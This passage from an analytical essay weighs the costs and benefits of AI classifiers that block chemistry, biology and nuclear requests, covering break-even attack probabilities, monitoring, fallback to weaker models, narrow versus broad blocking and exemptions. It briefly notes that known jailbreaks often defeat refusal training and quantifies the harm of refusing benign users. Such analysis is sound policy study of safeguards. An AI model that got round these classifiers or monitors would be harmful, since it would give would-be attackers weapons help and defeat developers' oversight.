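| Share of attacks stopped | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected harm prevented (*H*)** | **$2 million** | **$25,000** |

With these numbers, the developer should block in chemistry but not in nuclear technology. The chemistry result is fragile and reverses if the false-positive rate exceeds 1.5%, if the average block costs more than $7.50, or if the probability of an attack falls below about 1 in 670.

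In the nuclear example, even a classifier with no false positives would do more harm than good, because the loss of protection in biology alone exceeds the harm prevented. Yet the nuclear break-even probability is only 1 in 1.25 million, far lower than chemistry's, because the damage would be so great and so few people ask about the subject. The block would be worthwhile if the true probability were 1 in a million but not if it were 1 in 10 million, and no existing test can show which estimate is closer.

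The deciding unknown is therefore the probability that a model's help causes an attack. A developer can measure the false-positive rate with a few thousand harmless questions and ask users what they lose when a request is refused. Estimating the probability of an attack is harder, because attacks have hardly ever happened and the developer must also judge how much the model changes their likelihood.

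The laboratory trial illustrates how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose that without AI there would be one successful chemical attack every 250 years, and that the trial's estimates for biology tasks applied to chemical attacks. An uplift of 1.42 would add a yearly probability of about 1 in 600, just enough to justify the block in the example. An uplift of 2.62 would add about 1 in 154, more than four times the break-even point. At the bottom of the range, the model would add no risk, and the block would do harm without any benefit. Better classifiers cannot remove this uncertainty, but they reduce the harm from a wrong decision.

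### Graded responses

The calculation so far compares only two options, blocking a domain or leaving it alone. A developer can also use weaker measures, each with its own benefits and drawbacks.

| Response | What a benign user loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Some answers, with no clear boundary | Known jailbreaks often defeat it |
| Monitoring | Some privacy | The answer has already gone out |
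| Fallback | The difference between two models | The weaker model may still help an attacker |
| Blocking with exemptions | The whole answer, unless vetted | Some professions have no way to apply |

Monitoring can be worthwhile even where blocking is not. In the nuclear example, suppose that reviewing a flagged conversation costs 25 cents, because software does most of the reviewing, and that monitoring stops a fifth of attacks instead of half. Suppose also that it gives nobody a reason to look for jailbreaks. The 20,000 false alarms would then cost $5,000 a year, and monitoring would prevent $10,000 of expected harm. Blocking cost eight times as much as it saved, with the same probability of an attack. A real developer would also have to count the loss of privacy and the government's time, but the comparison shows why a monitor was a sensible first step for nuclear topics.

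Fallback reduces the cost of each block. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers trigger, so a diverted user still gets an Opus-level answer. If fallback cut the average cost in the chemistry example from $5 to $1 without reducing the number of attacks stopped, the break-even probability would fall from 1 in 670 to about 1 in 1,430, making the safeguard easier to justify.

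Fallback may stop fewer attacks than a complete block. Anthropic treats Opus 5, which now receives the diverted biology requests, as capable of giving significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. For those weapons, most of the protection comes from Opus 5's ASL-3 safeguards, and switching models adds little. If fallback stopped only a quarter of attacks, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 710, hardly better than for a complete block. Fallback is most useful for dangerous abilities that only the strongest model has.

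A developer also has to choose how much of a domain to block. Suppose a narrow chemistry classifier targets only content with no legitimate use, blocking 0.05% of benign chemistry requests and preventing 30% of attacks. A broad one also covers toxicology and molecular design, blocking 10% of benign requests and preventing 70% of attacks. With the other numbers unchanged, the narrow classifier is worth having if the yearly probability of an attack is above about 1 in 1,100, and the broad one seems worthwhile above about 1 in 130.

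That second figure is too generous to the broader classifier, because a developer that already has the narrow one should count only the protection and cost that the broader one adds. The extra 40 percentage points of protection cost almost $10 million a year, which is justified only if the probability is above about 1 in 80. A developer could therefore be right to block a small core of chemical-weapons content on weak evidence but need much stronger evidence to block toxicology.

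Exemptions reduce the cost of a broad block most when they reach the people who lose the most from it. A drug chemist who uses the model every day may lose far more than $5 per refusal, while a student with one homework question may lose almost nothing. A program that admits such chemists can therefore lower the total cost substantially even if it covers few users. Without a program for industrial chemists, the developer has to count their losses in full.

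Safeguards can also target particular routes to a weapon instead of whole domains. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, "covering the most likely vectors for this threat". That approach could block both a saxitoxin synthesis and a virus design while leaving most of chemistry and biology open. Anthropic would still have to identify the likely routes in each domain, which requires the kind of expert testing it has so far published mainly for biology.
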